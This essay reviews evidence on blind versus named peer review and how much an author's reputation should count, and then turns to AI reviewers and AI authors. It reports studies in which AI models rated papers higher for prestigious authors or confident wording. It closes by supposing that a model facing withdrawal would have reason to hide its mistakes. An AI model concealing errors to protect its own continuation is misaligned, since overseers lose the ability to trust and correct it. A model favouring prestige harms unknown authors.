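When reviewers saw names, submissions from students scored 0.53 points lower than those from more senior researchers. Without names, the gap was 0.18. The advantage of a top-20 institution also shrank, from 0.79 to 0.54, although that change could be due to chance. If decisions had used only the named reviews, students would have been 12 percentage points less likely to be accepted than comparable senior applicants, compared with a difference of about one percentage point using only the anonymous reviews.

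Five years later, Uchida counted the citations of every submission. Scores from anonymous review predicted citations as well as scores from named review. The papers each kind of review would have selected differed by at most about five citations on average, when a typical submission had about 26. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but knowing the authors' names apparently didn't help reviewers pick the papers that other researchers would later use.

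Who reviewed a paper also mattered more than whether the review was named or anonymous. Switching from named to anonymous scores would have replaced about 30% of the accepted papers, but Uchida attributes most of that change to differences between individual reviewers.

Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, found even more disagreement. They studied 530 submissions to a conference of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, each with at least three reviewers who saw names and three who did not. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same in both systems. Most of this disagreement probably has little to do with names. Tomkins and colleagues mention a NeurIPS experiment that sent some papers through two parallel reviews. Its results suggested that a second committee would have accepted only 38% to 64% of the papers the first one accepted. In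 INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025), Pleskac called variation between reviewers "by far the strongest effect we saw" and suggested choosing among the best submissions by lottery.

Names did have some influence. Reviewers who saw them favoured submissions with senior co-authors and gave lower ratings to Asian first authors than to white ones. They also favoured first authors who were PhD students, whereas at Cosyne seeing the names had hurt students. Perhaps these reviewers wanted to give newcomers a chance, while Cosyne's wanted experienced speakers. The effect of a name evidently depends on what reviewers want from a conference as well as on whom they trust.

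Pleskac and colleagues found that named and anonymous review predicted later publication about equally well. They concluded that showing names did not improve reviewing enough to justify the risk of favouring particular people or groups. But they warned that anonymity would not solve every problem.

Largent and Snodgrass report an older trial at a paediatrics journal in which the usual pattern was almost reversed. Senior authors with more previous articles got better scores from reviewers who could not see their names, but not from reviewers who could. The researchers who ran the trial thought the reviewers who could not see the names had recognised better work. If they were right, a long publication record was a sign of quality, and seeing the name somehow stopped reviewers from rewarding that quality.

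### Changes of policy at ICLR and IOP Publishing

Journals and conferences rarely run such trials. More often they change the rules for everyone, and researchers compare the results before and after. The conclusions can depend on how the data are analyzed. The database conference SIGMOD began hiding authors' names in 2001. One analysis found no effect on the acceptance of senior authors' papers, but another, using the same data and a more standard statistical test, found an effect.

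ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, switched to double-blind review in 2018. It publishes its reviews, so Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, could compare scores across years. They divided each year's papers into thirds by how often other researchers had cited the authors. Between 2017 and 2018, scores fell significantly only for the most-cited third. Acceptance rates did not change significantly for any third, possibly because many papers by well-known authors were good enough to be accepted anyway.

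Sun and colleagues see this as a reduction in prestige bias, but their other test gives weaker support for that reading. In 2017, expected scores were about 0.92 points lower for the least-cited authors than for the most-cited. After the switch the gap was about 0.82, a change that could easily be due to chance. By the same estimate, scores dropped by about 0.3 points for the most-cited authors and 0.2 for the least-cited. Much of the fall in the top third may therefore reflect tougher reviewing that year.

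The switch may also have led reviewers to reject fewer good papers. Papers that ICLR rejected in 2018 received fewer citations over the next two years than those it had rejected in 2017. But Sun and colleagues point out that reviewers may instead have been harder on unusual ideas, because they could no longer see when a risky idea came from a respected author. Unusual ideas often take longer to attract citations.

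In 2020 ICLR replaced its ten possible scores with four, which may have done more to reduce the advantage of highly ranked authors, though it has no obvious connection to names. Before the change, the chance of acceptance was about three percentage points lower for every ten percentiles down the ranking of authors. Afterwards it was slightly under two points lower. Perhaps a reviewer with only four scores can't add one point for a familiar name. But this compares two different years, and other things may have changed.

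IOP Publishing, which runs journals in the physical sciences, began encouraging authors in November 2020 to remove their names from manuscripts, but didn't check whether they had. It estimated that full enforcement would take editors 1,878 hours a year. The American Economic Association had given up double-blind review in 2011, partly because of administrative costs.

Forty-nine of IOP's 57 journals adopted the policy, at different times over about a year. Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy (2023), in *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors’ identities*, could therefore compare journals that had changed with journals that had not yet done so. They had data on 156,015 submissions, although they could find citation records for only about half of the first authors. These are the changes after the policy began, in percentage points:

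| First author's earlier citations | Favourable first review | Final acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2.4 | +5.6 |
| 1 to 100 | −1.8 | −4.6 |
| More than 100 | −1.0 (could be chance) | −2.2 (could be chance) |

Only 22% of authors removed their names under the new policy, so these averages include many papers whose reviewers could still see the names. Smirnova and colleagues estimated that anonymity itself raised the chance of acceptance by about 19 percentage points for authors with no citations and lowered it by about 15 for the middle group. Those estimates assume that the policy affected decisions only through the papers that became anonymous. As a check, they examined editors' initial decisions about whether to send papers for review. Editors could see the names throughout, and the policy had no clear effect on those decisions.

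The most-cited authors removed their names less often than others, but 19% still did. This could help the policy last, because if only unknown authors hid their names, reviewers might begin to treat a missing name as a bad sign.

The least established authors clearly gained from anonymity in IOP's journals, unlike at the *American Economic Review*. But Blank classified authors by university, while Smirnova and colleagues counted the first author's citations, and an uncited first author might well be a student at a famous university.

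### Papers whose authors reviewers could look up

Preprints can reveal who wrote an anonymous submission. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this in *Who Pays for Open Review?* to compare submissions to ICLR 2026, where reviewing was officially double-blind. A software fault prompted the study by exposing authors' and reviewers' identities at several conferences in November 2025, after which some researchers called for fully open review.

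Zhao and colleagues collected ratings for more than 18,000 submissions and searched for each paper on the preprint server arXiv. If a preprint had appeared before reviewing began on 10 October 2025, they treated the paper as open in practice, since a reviewer could search for the title and find the authors. If no preprint had appeared by the decisions in January, they treated it as blind. They excluded papers posted between those dates.

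They also placed each author's institution on a ten-step scale of prestige and measured how much the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose with each step. It rose by 0.050 points per step among blind papers and 0.071 among open papers, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.008). From the bottom of the prestige scale to the top, that is about 0.45 points for blind papers and 0.64 for open ones. So most of the advantage of prestigious institutions was present even when reviewers had no preprint to find, and the extra advantage among open papers was at most about 0.2 points. When Zhao and colleagues used only the first author's institution, the difference between blind and open papers was too small to detect.

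Their model explains why they compare slopes. Suppose that reviewers add γ points for each unit of reputation, π. If they can't see the author, they assume the average reputation, π̄. Revealing the name then changes the rating by

γ × (π − π̄)

which is positive for authors above the average and negative for those below it. Better-known authors may also write better papers, but that raises ratings in both groups, so the difference between the slopes should isolate γ. In this model, showing names transfers points from unknown authors to known ones, leaving the average where it was. WSDM fits this, because the two groups of reviewers there gave similar scores overall. The *American Economic Review* and Cosyne don't fit so well, because reviewers at both were harsher on average when they couldn't see names.

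A difference of 0.2 points would rarely save a bad paper, but it can matter near the borderline. In one of their analyses of open papers, moving up one step of institutional prestige raised the chance of an average rating of at least 4.5 by 2.5 percentage points. For a rating of at least 2 or at least 7, the increase was 0.3 percentage points or less. Many papers have ratings near the borderline, so even if every paper got the same small bonus, more would cross the line there than anywhere else. The larger increase there therefore doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers rely more on names when they are undecided.

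The main weakness is that authors chose whether to post a preprint. Those who did came from more prestigious institutions, with an average world ranking of 343 against 427 for the others. They may also have differed in other ways. For example, leading groups might post early when they are proud of a paper, while lesser-known groups might post whatever they have finished. Ratings would then rise more steeply with prestige among preprints even if no reviewer looked up an author.

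For this reason, Zhao and colleagues describe their estimate as an upper limit on the effect of reputation. That is reasonable if the main problem is that authors chose which papers to post. But some reviewers of the open papers surely never looked for the authors, so printing the names on every paper could have a larger effect than they measured.

### AI models as reviewers

To separate the effect of an author's reputation from that of the paper itself, Zhao and colleagues asked five recent AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI to rate 600 of the ICLR submissions. Each model rated each paper four times, once with no author described and once each with an author of low, middling or high reputation. The prompts contained no real names. The low-reputation author was described as "a less established researcher with limited prior publications", and the high-reputation author as well known in the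 field, with over 100,000 citations.

In four of the five models (all but GPT-5.6 Sol), the average rating was 0.2 to 0.6 points higher for the high-reputation author than for the low-reputation one. The difference was 0.5 for Claude Opus 5. The text of the paper did not change, so the description of the author is the most likely cause.

The effect persisted when the models had more of the paper to judge. In the main test, they saw only the abstract and introduction. The average gap between high and low reputation was 0.39 points when they saw only the abstract and 0.32 when they read the full main text. The exact size is uncertain because Zhao and colleagues give an average gap of 0.32 in one comparison and 0.18 in another for the same instructions and the same parts of the paper. The description was also blunter than anything a reviewer would normally see, and a model might react less to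 an ordinary name and address.

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested more realistic information on an older and weaker model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They took ten recent papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and attached invented authors from two prestigious universities, Harvard and Stanford, and two less prestigious ones, Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus. They collected more than 400,000 responses from the model, which acted sometimes as an editor and sometimes as a reviewer.

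The less prestigious universities lowered the model's quality scores by about 1% when it acted as editor and 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. These differences are tiny, but the editor's penalty appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences. Recommendations to reject rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, which was barely significant. All ten papers had already been published in a leading journal, so few were likely to be borderline. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for ordinary submissions, but they didn't test any.

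The model may have learned these associations from its training data. When the team asked another OpenAI model to invent CVs for the same authors, it gave those at Harvard and Stanford more publications and citations, and was far more likely to give them tenure. In reality, tenure is more common at universities that do less research. Howell and colleagues suggest that companies have trained models to avoid some racial and gender biases but have not given similar attention to institutional prestige.

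Replacing human reviewers with AI models does not remove the reliance on names, and a journal that used them would still have reason to hide who wrote a paper. Howell and colleagues think hiding this should be easier with a model than with people, because a model without internet access has only the text it receives. But while they were preparing their ten papers, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of them, even with the names removed. The published versions had appeared after the model's training data ended, but that data already included preprints or news coverage of the work. The team had to alter the titles and abstracts before the model stopped recognising the papers.

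## When an author's past work is fair evidence about a new paper

Reviewers of a finance paper by Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua judged it more favorably under Smith's name than under Inoua's. This shows that the name influenced their verdicts, but not that the verdicts were wrong, since nobody knew how good the paper was. If an author's earlier papers help predict the quality of the next one, a reviewer who disregards them is ignoring evidence. How much weight they deserve depends on how consistent the author's work is and how much reviewers can learn about the new paper's quality by reviewing it.

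### How much weight a name deserves

Suppose the quality of an author's papers varies around the author's own average, m, with variance t. Variance measures spread, so a small t means that the author's papers are all about equally good. A reviewer gives a new paper a score, s, which equals its true quality plus a random error with variance v. If quality and error both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of the paper's quality is

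(v × m + t × s) / (v + t)

A new paper's quality can be estimated as a weighted average of the quality of the author's past work and the paper's review score. Past work gets more weight when reviews are unreliable and less when the author's work varies widely in quality.

Suppose one author's past papers have averaged 7 and another's have averaged 5. Each submits a new paper that scores 6, and t is 1 for both authors. If v is also 1, the estimate is (7 + 6) / 2 = 6.5 for the first author's paper and 5.5 for the second's. If reviews are much less reliable, with v = 9, the estimates are (9 × 7 + 6) / 10 = 6.9 and 5.1.

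| Error variance of the review (v) | Estimate, author averaging 7 | Estimate, author averaging 5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a perfect review) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 6.9 | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited (a worthless review) | 7.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

An author's name should count for more when a review reveals less about the paper's quality. A claim about the product of two primes belongs in the top row, and the 40-page safety argument near the bottom. Reputation therefore carries the most weight in the fields where it is hardest to test, and mistakes about an author also do the most damage there. If a reviewer believes an author averages 7 when the truth is 6, their estimate of the paper will be too high by 0.5 when v is 1, and by 0.9 when v is 9.

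The formula assumes that the reviewer knows m, but in practice the reviewer has to guess it from the author's earlier papers. If reviews in a field reveal little about new papers, they probably revealed little about the author's earlier ones too. Uncertainty about m has the same effect as a larger t. If the reviewer's guess of each author's m has a variance of 3, t is in effect 4, and the estimates with v = 9 move from 6.9 and 5.1 to about 6.7 and 5.3. The author's name still matters, but less than it would if the reviewer knew m.

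A journal can also rely less on authors' names by getting more reviews of each paper. The average of nine independent reviews, each with an error variance of 9, has an error variance of 1. But averaging does not remove an error that all the reviewers share. The reviewers in Okike's study missed most of the planted mistakes, and a few more reviewers of the same kind might have missed them too.

Using the formula is a form of statistical discrimination, which means judging an individual case by its group's average. Here the case is one paper and the group is everything its author has written. Suppose the author who averages 5 writes an excellent paper, and the reviewer correctly scores it 8. With v = 9, the estimate is only 5.3, while the same paper and score would get 7.1 if the other author had written it. The low estimate is sensible on average, because most of this author's 8s will be reviewers'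 errors, but it is badly wrong about this paper. When the reviewer knows only the author's university, the group is much wider, and the author is judged partly on other people's papers.

### When fame and reliability come apart

The inference works only if m reflects the quality of the author's past papers. Reviewers often know only how famous the author is, which may have little to do with that quality.

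Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, estimated how likely psychology papers were to replicate, meaning that another team repeating the study would get the same result. Papers by authors with more publications and citations tended to have higher estimates. Neither the prestige of the author's university nor the paper's own citation count made a difference. This would suggest that reviewers should consider a researcher's own record and ignore the university's prestige.

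But no one had tried to replicate most of those papers. The estimates for more than 14,000 papers came from a machine learning model trained on the text of 388 replicated studies. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found duplicates in the training data and showed that the model's estimates also varied with irrelevant features such as language style. Experienced authors may score higher simply because of how they write, so the result is only weak support for trusting their records.

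Fame can also bring more fame. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that well-known scientists get too much credit for their contributions, and unknown scientists too little for comparable ones. He named the effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew: "unto every one that hath shall be given". Merton relied heavily on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates, who described the effect even though they benefited from it. One physicist recalled his irritation when he worked something out early in his career and a famous colleague got the credit. He said that now he was famous himself, he was probably getting credit for other people's ideas.

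A reviewer who estimates this physicist's m from his fame will set it too high, because other people did some of the work he is famous for. Prizes also distort the estimate. The French Academy has only 40 seats, and Merton used "the 41st chair" for people who were as good as its members but never got in. Similarly, the best scientist without a Nobel prize may have nearly the same track record as the last one to win it, but far less prestige.

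Scientists also use names to decide what to read. Merton cites a study by the American Psychological Association in which the author's identity accounted for 15% to 23% of psychologists' choices of articles. Readers who expect a famous author's paper to be important read it more carefully and get more out of it, which seems to confirm their expectation. An equally good paper by an unknown author might never be read that carefully.

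Merton retells a story about a manuscript by the physicist Lord Rayleigh that was missing his name. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science rejected it as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it. The second verdict was probably better, since Rayleigh was a very good physicist. But the committee would have had no reason to reconsider the same paper from an unknown author. Merton warned that deferring to authority in this way holds back knowledge, though he admitted that almost nothing was known about how often editors and reviewers did it.

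Even an accurate reputation can count for too much if several people adjust for it in turn. In the example of the two authors with v = 1, a reviewer who sees their names adjusts their scores from 6 each to 6.5 and 5.5. If the editor mistakes these for raw scores and adjusts for the names again, they become 6.75 and 5.25. The gap has grown from 1 point to 1.5 with no new evidence about either paper. The editor could avoid this by recovering the raw scores, but would need to know how much the reviewer had adjusted them. At IOP Publishing, Smirnova and colleagues found that voluntary anonymity helped uncited authors more in final acceptance than in first reviews. Repeated adjustment for names could explain this, although a small change in reviews can also change a larger share of decisions.

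### Who gets the benefit of the doubt at ICLR

To find out whether decision-makers rely too much on authors' names, researchers need to know what happened to the papers afterwards. In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) studied 10,416 borderline submissions to ICLR between 2019 and 2025, meaning those with average scores close to the point where papers had an even chance of acceptance. Reviewers' scores did not decide these cases, so the area chairs had to. Because ICLR makes rejected submissions public, the team could trace what happened to most of them.

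Area chairs accepted papers less often when no author was from a top-25 computer science institution, even when the reviewers' scores were the same. Ibrahim and colleagues split their data into two halves and found a gap of 0.5 percentage points in one and 1.6 in the other. The gap was wider without adjusting for scores, and it reached 10.5 points in 2021. Scores hardly differed between the two groups, partly because the team had selected papers with similar scores.

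The gap at equal scores is small enough to be due to chance. When the team randomly shuffled the prestige labels among each year's papers, about 27% of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large. As planned in advance, the team repeated this part of the analysis on ICLR 2026 and found a gap of 2.8 points among 5,486 borderline papers. Only about 3% of shuffles produced a gap that large.

That is better evidence, but *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* says the identity leak of November 2025 came in the middle of the discussion period. *ICLR 2026 Response to Security Incident* mentions a circulating dataset of 10,000 submissions. Some area chairs may have learned authors' names from the leak, so the gap could have been larger than in a normal year.

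In the 2019–2025 data, the gap was 3.4 points for papers whose authors had posted a preprint before the decision and 0.2 points for the rest. Zhao and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern in reviewers' ratings. An area chair can spot a weakness in an anonymous manuscript whether or not a preprint exists, so knowing who wrote the papers would explain the difference more easily than better reading would. The area chairs need not have broken any rules, since ICLR allows preprints and they may have come across one by accident. However, authors decide which papers to post, and nobody knows which preprints the area chairs had seen.

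### What later citations can and cannot settle

A gap at equal scores could mean that area chairs held authors from less prestigious institutions to a higher standard, or that they noticed real differences in quality that the scores had missed. To tell these apart, Ibrahim and colleagues adapted a method from Johann Gaebler and Sharad Goel's *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024). The test indicates discrimination against a group only if decision-makers accept its cases less often and the accepted cases turn out better, as they should if only the strongest got through. In simulations, the test was almost always right when it indicated discrimination, but it was often inconclusive.

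If area chairs had set a higher bar for less prestigious institutions, accepted papers from those institutions should have done better later than other accepted papers with the same scores. Rejected papers from those institutions should also have done better than other rejected papers, because a stricter bar turns away more good work. Ibrahim and colleagues used five measures of later success: citations, two kinds of novelty, how far a paper displaced earlier work, and where rejected papers eventually appeared. They made the same comparisons for authors' country and gender, for a total of 27 tests.

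None of the 27 tests gave evidence that area chairs had set a higher bar for a group they accepted less often. For institutional prestige, the clear differences went the other way. Among papers with the same scores, accepted papers from less prestigious institutions later received fewer citations than accepted papers from prestigious ones, by about 0.07 standard deviations, and the gap for rejected papers was about 0.10. Area chairs had not accepted fewer papers from outside Western, rich, democratic countries at the same scores, although the accepted ones did get more citations, which on its own would suggest discrimination.

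The team did not interpret ten of the 27 tests because their error estimates were too unstable, so the null result rests on the other 17. It is most informative about citations of accepted papers, where the data were good enough to detect a moderate difference. The team could trace only about 70% of the rejected papers. Depending on what happened to the untraced papers, rejected papers from less prestigious institutions might have done considerably worse or somewhat better than other rejected papers.

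Ibrahim and colleagues think the results are consistent with area chairs using an author's institution as an accurate guide to quality. The estimation formula shows why the test would not detect this. Suppose an area chair accepts any paper with an estimated quality above 6, and reviews have v = 1. With t = 1, papers from a group that averages 7 need a score of 5, because (7 + 5) / 2 is 6. Papers from a group that averages 5 need a score of 7. Barely accepted papers from both groups have the same expected quality, so their later success should be about the same. If the area chair overestimated the difference between the groups, the second group's barely accepted papers would turn out better.

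Institutions ranked 11th to 25th had an advantage of about 1.7 points over those outside the top 25, but the top ten had an advantage of only 0.5 points. This fits the explanation poorly, because if area chairs were using accurate information about institutions, the top ten should have gained most, provided that their papers really were the best. The differences are small, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance, so it may mean little. They also acknowledge that they cannot show that any area chair guessed an institution, or that such guesses would have been accurate.

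Citations also make it hard to rule out that papers from less prestigious institutions had to meet a higher standard to be accepted. Suppose that these accepted papers were better, by enough to earn 0.10 standard deviations more citations if everyone read them fairly. If prestige gave the other papers a boost of 0.17, the less prestigious group would still end up 0.07 behind, which is what the team found. The Matthew effect could therefore hide the unfairness that the test was meant to detect. The team adjusted for how widely the authors had been cited before, but this may not remove the whole advantage of a large network and a well-known institution. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* raises a more general problem, that citation counts in the behavioural and brain sciences miss some signs of good research.

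For these reasons, Ibrahim and colleagues say that the null result does not excuse the area chairs' decisions. ICLR hides authors' names so that area chairs will not use them to guess a paper's quality, even if those guesses would be accurate. A rejection may also have lasting effects. Rejected papers from less prestigious institutions ended up in lower-ranked venues than the extent of their revisions would predict, perhaps because their authors had less time and support to try a leading conference again.

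### An accurate guess can still be unfair

The philosopher Remco Heesen has argued that using an author's record can be good for readers and unjust to authors at the same time. In *When journal editors play favorites* (2017), he considers an editor who cares only about quality and combines reviews with past work in the way described above. The editor knows the average quality of some authors' papers but must treat the other authors as average members of the field. Heesen proves that a selective journal with such an editor will accept a larger share of papers from the authors the editor knows, even if those authors are no better as a group.

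In *On Equitable Non-Anonymous Review*, McCutcheon (2020) works through a simple version. Quality averages 0 across the field, the editor accepts papers with an estimated quality above 2, and all the variances are 1. The editor then accepts 5.1% of papers by known authors and 4.2% of papers by unknown ones. Knowing an author's average raises some estimates and lowers others, and when the bar is high, the raised estimates add more acceptances than the lowered ones remove.

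If an author's papers average 1.5 and a new one scores 2.8, an editor who knows the author estimates the new paper's quality at (1.5 + 2.8) / 2, or 2.15, and accepts it. An editor who doesn't know the author has to shrink the score towards the field's average of 0, estimates 1.87, and rejects the paper. In this example, only authors who average more than 1, about one in six, gain from being known, and the rest would do better if the editor didn't know them.

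Readers benefit slightly, because the accepted papers by known authors average about 2.51 in quality, against 2.47 for the others. Heesen cites studies of economics and accounting journals in which papers by authors with a connection to the editor received more citations than other papers. If editors had mainly been doing favours for friends, those papers should have received fewer citations, although good connections might also bring citations.

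Heesen still thinks the practice wrongs the unknown author of a good paper, because an editor who knew that author would give them more credibility. The editor isn't at fault for not knowing the author, but could choose not to see any names. Heesen therefore recommends triple-anonymous review, which hides authors' names from the editor as well as the reviewers. Two papers of the same quality then have the same chance of acceptance, whoever wrote them.

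McCutcheon replies that this wastes information, and that an editor can treat the two groups equally by reviewing unfamiliar authors' papers more thoroughly. In his example, the editor gets two reviews for each paper by an unfamiliar author and one for each paper by a familiar author. Both groups then have an acceptance rate of 4.2%, and the editor is equally sure about both.

This makes the groups equal, but not the authors within them. Under McCutcheon's scheme, a paper with a true quality of exactly 2 has about a 16% chance of acceptance if the editor doesn't know the author. If the editor knows the author's average, the chance is 50% for an author who averages 2 and about 0.2% for one who averages 0. Heesen objected that equally good papers get unequal treatment, and McCutcheon's scheme doesn't fix that. It does show that journals can offset an unknown author's disadvantage by spending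 more effort on the work itself. McCutcheon concedes that few real editors know authors as well as the model assumes, so his argument gives only limited support to showing authors' names in practice.

Real editors may also have prejudices, and a name can reveal an author's gender as well as their record. Heesen calculated how much prejudice would cancel out the benefit to readers of letting editors see names. In one version of the model, a journal that accepts about 23% of papers loses that benefit once prejudice makes men's acceptance rate 2.2 percentage points higher than women's. The figure varies a lot with the assumptions, so Heesen draws no general conclusion about whether readers gain overall. Giving the editor an anonymous author's citation record would avoid the prejudice, but Heesen rejects this too, because it would still treat equally good papers differently and citations may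 be a poor measure of an author's quality.

Readers also need a journal to publish varied work, not only work of high average quality. Heesen and Romeijn argue in *Epistemic Diversity and Editor Decisions* that even impartial editors will tend to favour established research programmes, because editors can judge familiar kinds of work more accurately. Heesen and Romeijn call this a statistical Matthew effect. A field could then lose some variety without anyone intending it, and researchers might be slow to notice if the established programme was mistaken.

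Heesen makes an exception for mathematics and for the parts of the humanities that use abstract argument. In a laboratory science, readers have to trust that the author ran the experiment carefully, so it helps to know whose laboratory it was. A reader who works carefully through a proof or a philosophical argument has reproduced it and doesn't need to take anything on trust. Heesen argues that in these fields, showing authors' names brings readers no benefit to offset the harm from prejudice.

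If this is right, names should count for very little in conceptual alignment research, which is largely abstract argument. But Heesen assumes a reader with enough time and skill to check every step, so v in the formula is close to zero. The reviewer with one day to read 40 pages doesn't have that much time. More time might not be enough either, as the long disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano suggests, because a reader can follow every step and still miss a poor definition or an overlooked case. The author's record is some evidence of how likely such flaws are, although using it will sometimes mean rejecting a good paper because its author is unknown.

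## What readers lose when an AI system is the author

A reviewer who uses an author's record to judge a new paper assumes that whoever earned the record also wrote the paper, took as much care over it as before, and would suffer if colleagues found a serious mistake. These assumptions are usually safe enough with a human author that nobody thinks about them, but all of them can fail with an AI system. Reviewers have also lost good writing as a clue to quality that didn't depend on the author's name, because writing well no longer takes much effort.

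### When good writing stopped being a good sign

It used to be hard to write well about something you didn't understand, so reviewers could treat good prose as a rough sign of good research. Suppose that 40% of submissions are strong, and that 80% of the strong ones and 30% of the weak ones are well written. A well-written paper then has a 64% chance of being strong, because 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.18) = 0.64. If a language model can make every paper well written, that chance falls to 40%, and reviewers can no longer use the prose to help identify strong papers.

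In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which together cover most of the natural and social sciences. To detect AI-assisted writing, they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared its word choices with those in the originals, and looked for the same pattern in later abstracts. They scored each text's complexity by the length of its sentences and words, and counted a preprint posted since 2023 as good if a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published it by June 2024.

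Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no sign of AI help, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The same reversal appeared for promotional language, and in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024. So among AI-assisted papers, the weaker ones tended to have more complex and promotional prose, perhaps because researchers with the weakest results left most of the writing to the model.

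Another possible explanation is that reviewers found the most elaborate AI-assisted papers easiest to recognise, disliked their style, and rejected more of them regardless of the quality of the research. The detection method also used only abstracts and would miss text that an author had edited heavily. Authors chose whether to use a model, and those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. The data end before reasoning models arrived, and Kusumegi and colleagues say newer models could strengthen or reverse the effects.

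Authors who began using language models posted between 36% and 60% more preprints than similar authors who didn't, depending on the server. The increase was as high as 89% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions. Some of them were probably good scientists whose English had counted against them. But Kusumegi and colleagues warn that once writing quality no longer helps editors and reviewers judge research, they may rely more on "author pedigree and institutional affiliation", which would take away some of what these scientists gained. This would disadvantage an AI author even more, because its only pedigree is its developer's.

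Readers can also look for signs of care in how an author handles uncertainty, but AI reviewers seem to penalise cautious wording. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance?*, rewrote 504 submissions to ICLR 2026 in more confident and more cautious language, keeping the content as close to the original as they could. All six AI models they tested scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one. The effect was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious version higher for only 6%. For 21% of papers, its scores would have meant that only the confident version was accepted.

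But the cautious versions used about 14 hedging expressions per thousand words, against 1.5 in the originals, and only two of the six models scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. So most of the effect is probably a penalty for heavy hedging. That is still a problem for conceptual work, where an honest author often has a lot to hedge.

### Which system wrote the paper?

A track record is useful only if it belongs to an identifiable author. Human researchers change slowly over a career, and readers can usually assume that the same person wrote last year's paper and this year's. That assumption is harder to make about The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, runs machine learning experiments and writes up the results.

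In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that the more independent version of the system used four models. OpenAI's o3 proposed the ideas and criticised the code, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code, GPT-4o looked at the figures, and o4-mini helped with reviewing. Other software searched the literature and managed the experiments. A longer version of the paper, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), explains that the team picked a model for each job through small pilot runs and can replace any of them without redesigning the system.

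The AI Scientist team's automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers produced with newer models and to papers with a larger budget for experiments. A record under the name "The AI Scientist" could therefore mix results from systems of very different ability. Keeping a separate record for each version would help, but only if a version is defined by its instructions, tools and budget as well as its models.

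An AI system's track record might leave out how many drafts people threw away. Lu and colleagues selected the most promising outputs by hand at each stage, checking, for example, whether the code did what the idea called for, and ended up with three papers to submit. As they point out, the system would have written the same three papers without this filtering, along with others, at greater cost, but someone would still have had to find the three. A reader who expects the system's next paper to be as good is also relying on the people who made the selection.

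Developers of other systems have reported similar odds. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) says that its team generated about ten ideas for each one that worked, and that people ruled out some of these ideas. It also cites a project in which about 5,000 ideas led to 21 real advances.

Choosing the most convincing of many drafts can produce a flawed paper that looks sound, even though discarding bad ideas is good practice. Suppose 10% of a system's flawed drafts would convince a careful reader. With one flawed draft, a developer has a 10% chance of having something convincing to submit. With ten independent flawed drafts, the chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and with 50 it is over 99%. Readers who see only the submitted paper can't tell how many drafts the developer chose from.

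Human authors abandon drafts too, but someone who needs six months to write a paper can't write 50 and keep the best. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that produced 166 papers in 417 hours, at an average cost of about $1,120 each. At that rate, 50 papers would cost about $56,000, less than many researchers' salaries. The team made all 166 public, including the weak ones, along with the code and experiment logs. Readers rarely have a record that includes the failures, even for human authors.

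### What an AI system could lose

Economists have an explanation for why a good reputation can make people behave well. In 1981 Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued that when customers can't judge quality before they buy, they pay extra to a firm they trust, and a firm that cheats them loses that extra income for good. The firm therefore does better by selling good products if that income is worth more than the money it would save by making bad ones.

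In 1983 Carl Shapiro argued that a new firm has to earn its reputation by selling good products cheaply until customers recognise their quality. The higher prices it charges later are the return on that investment. Starting again under a new name is expensive for a cheat because it means making the investment again.

The same reasoning can apply to a researcher deciding how carefully to check a paper. Let g be the work saved by being careless, b the value of a good name each year, r the interest rate, and d the chance that someone discovers the carelessness. If discovery would destroy the author's good name permanently, care pays when

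d × b / r > g

Suppose that carelessness saves an author three months of work, a good reputation is worth one month of work a year, and the interest rate is 5%. Losing that reputation is then equivalent to losing 1 / 0.05 = 20 months of work, so the author is better off being careful if the chance of discovery is above 3 / 20 = 15%. The chance may well be that high for a calculation that anyone can rerun. It could be much lower for the 40-page safety argument, because readers may never agree that there was a mistake. Reputation therefore puts the least pressure on authors in the kind of work where readers most need to trust them, though many researchers also care about being right.

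This account fits AI systems badly, because the developer, not the model, collects the income from a good reputation. Models are also in use for only a short time. If a developer replaced a model after a year, a model that did benefit from its reputation could lose only about a year of that benefit. In the example, that is one month, which would not justify three months of checking even if discovery were certain.

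A developer can retrain or withdraw a model that writes a bad paper, but the threat of this improves the paper only if it changes how the model works beforehand. That influence may not be desirable, because a model that worked carefully to avoid being withdrawn would also have a reason to hide its mistakes, as human authors sometimes do.

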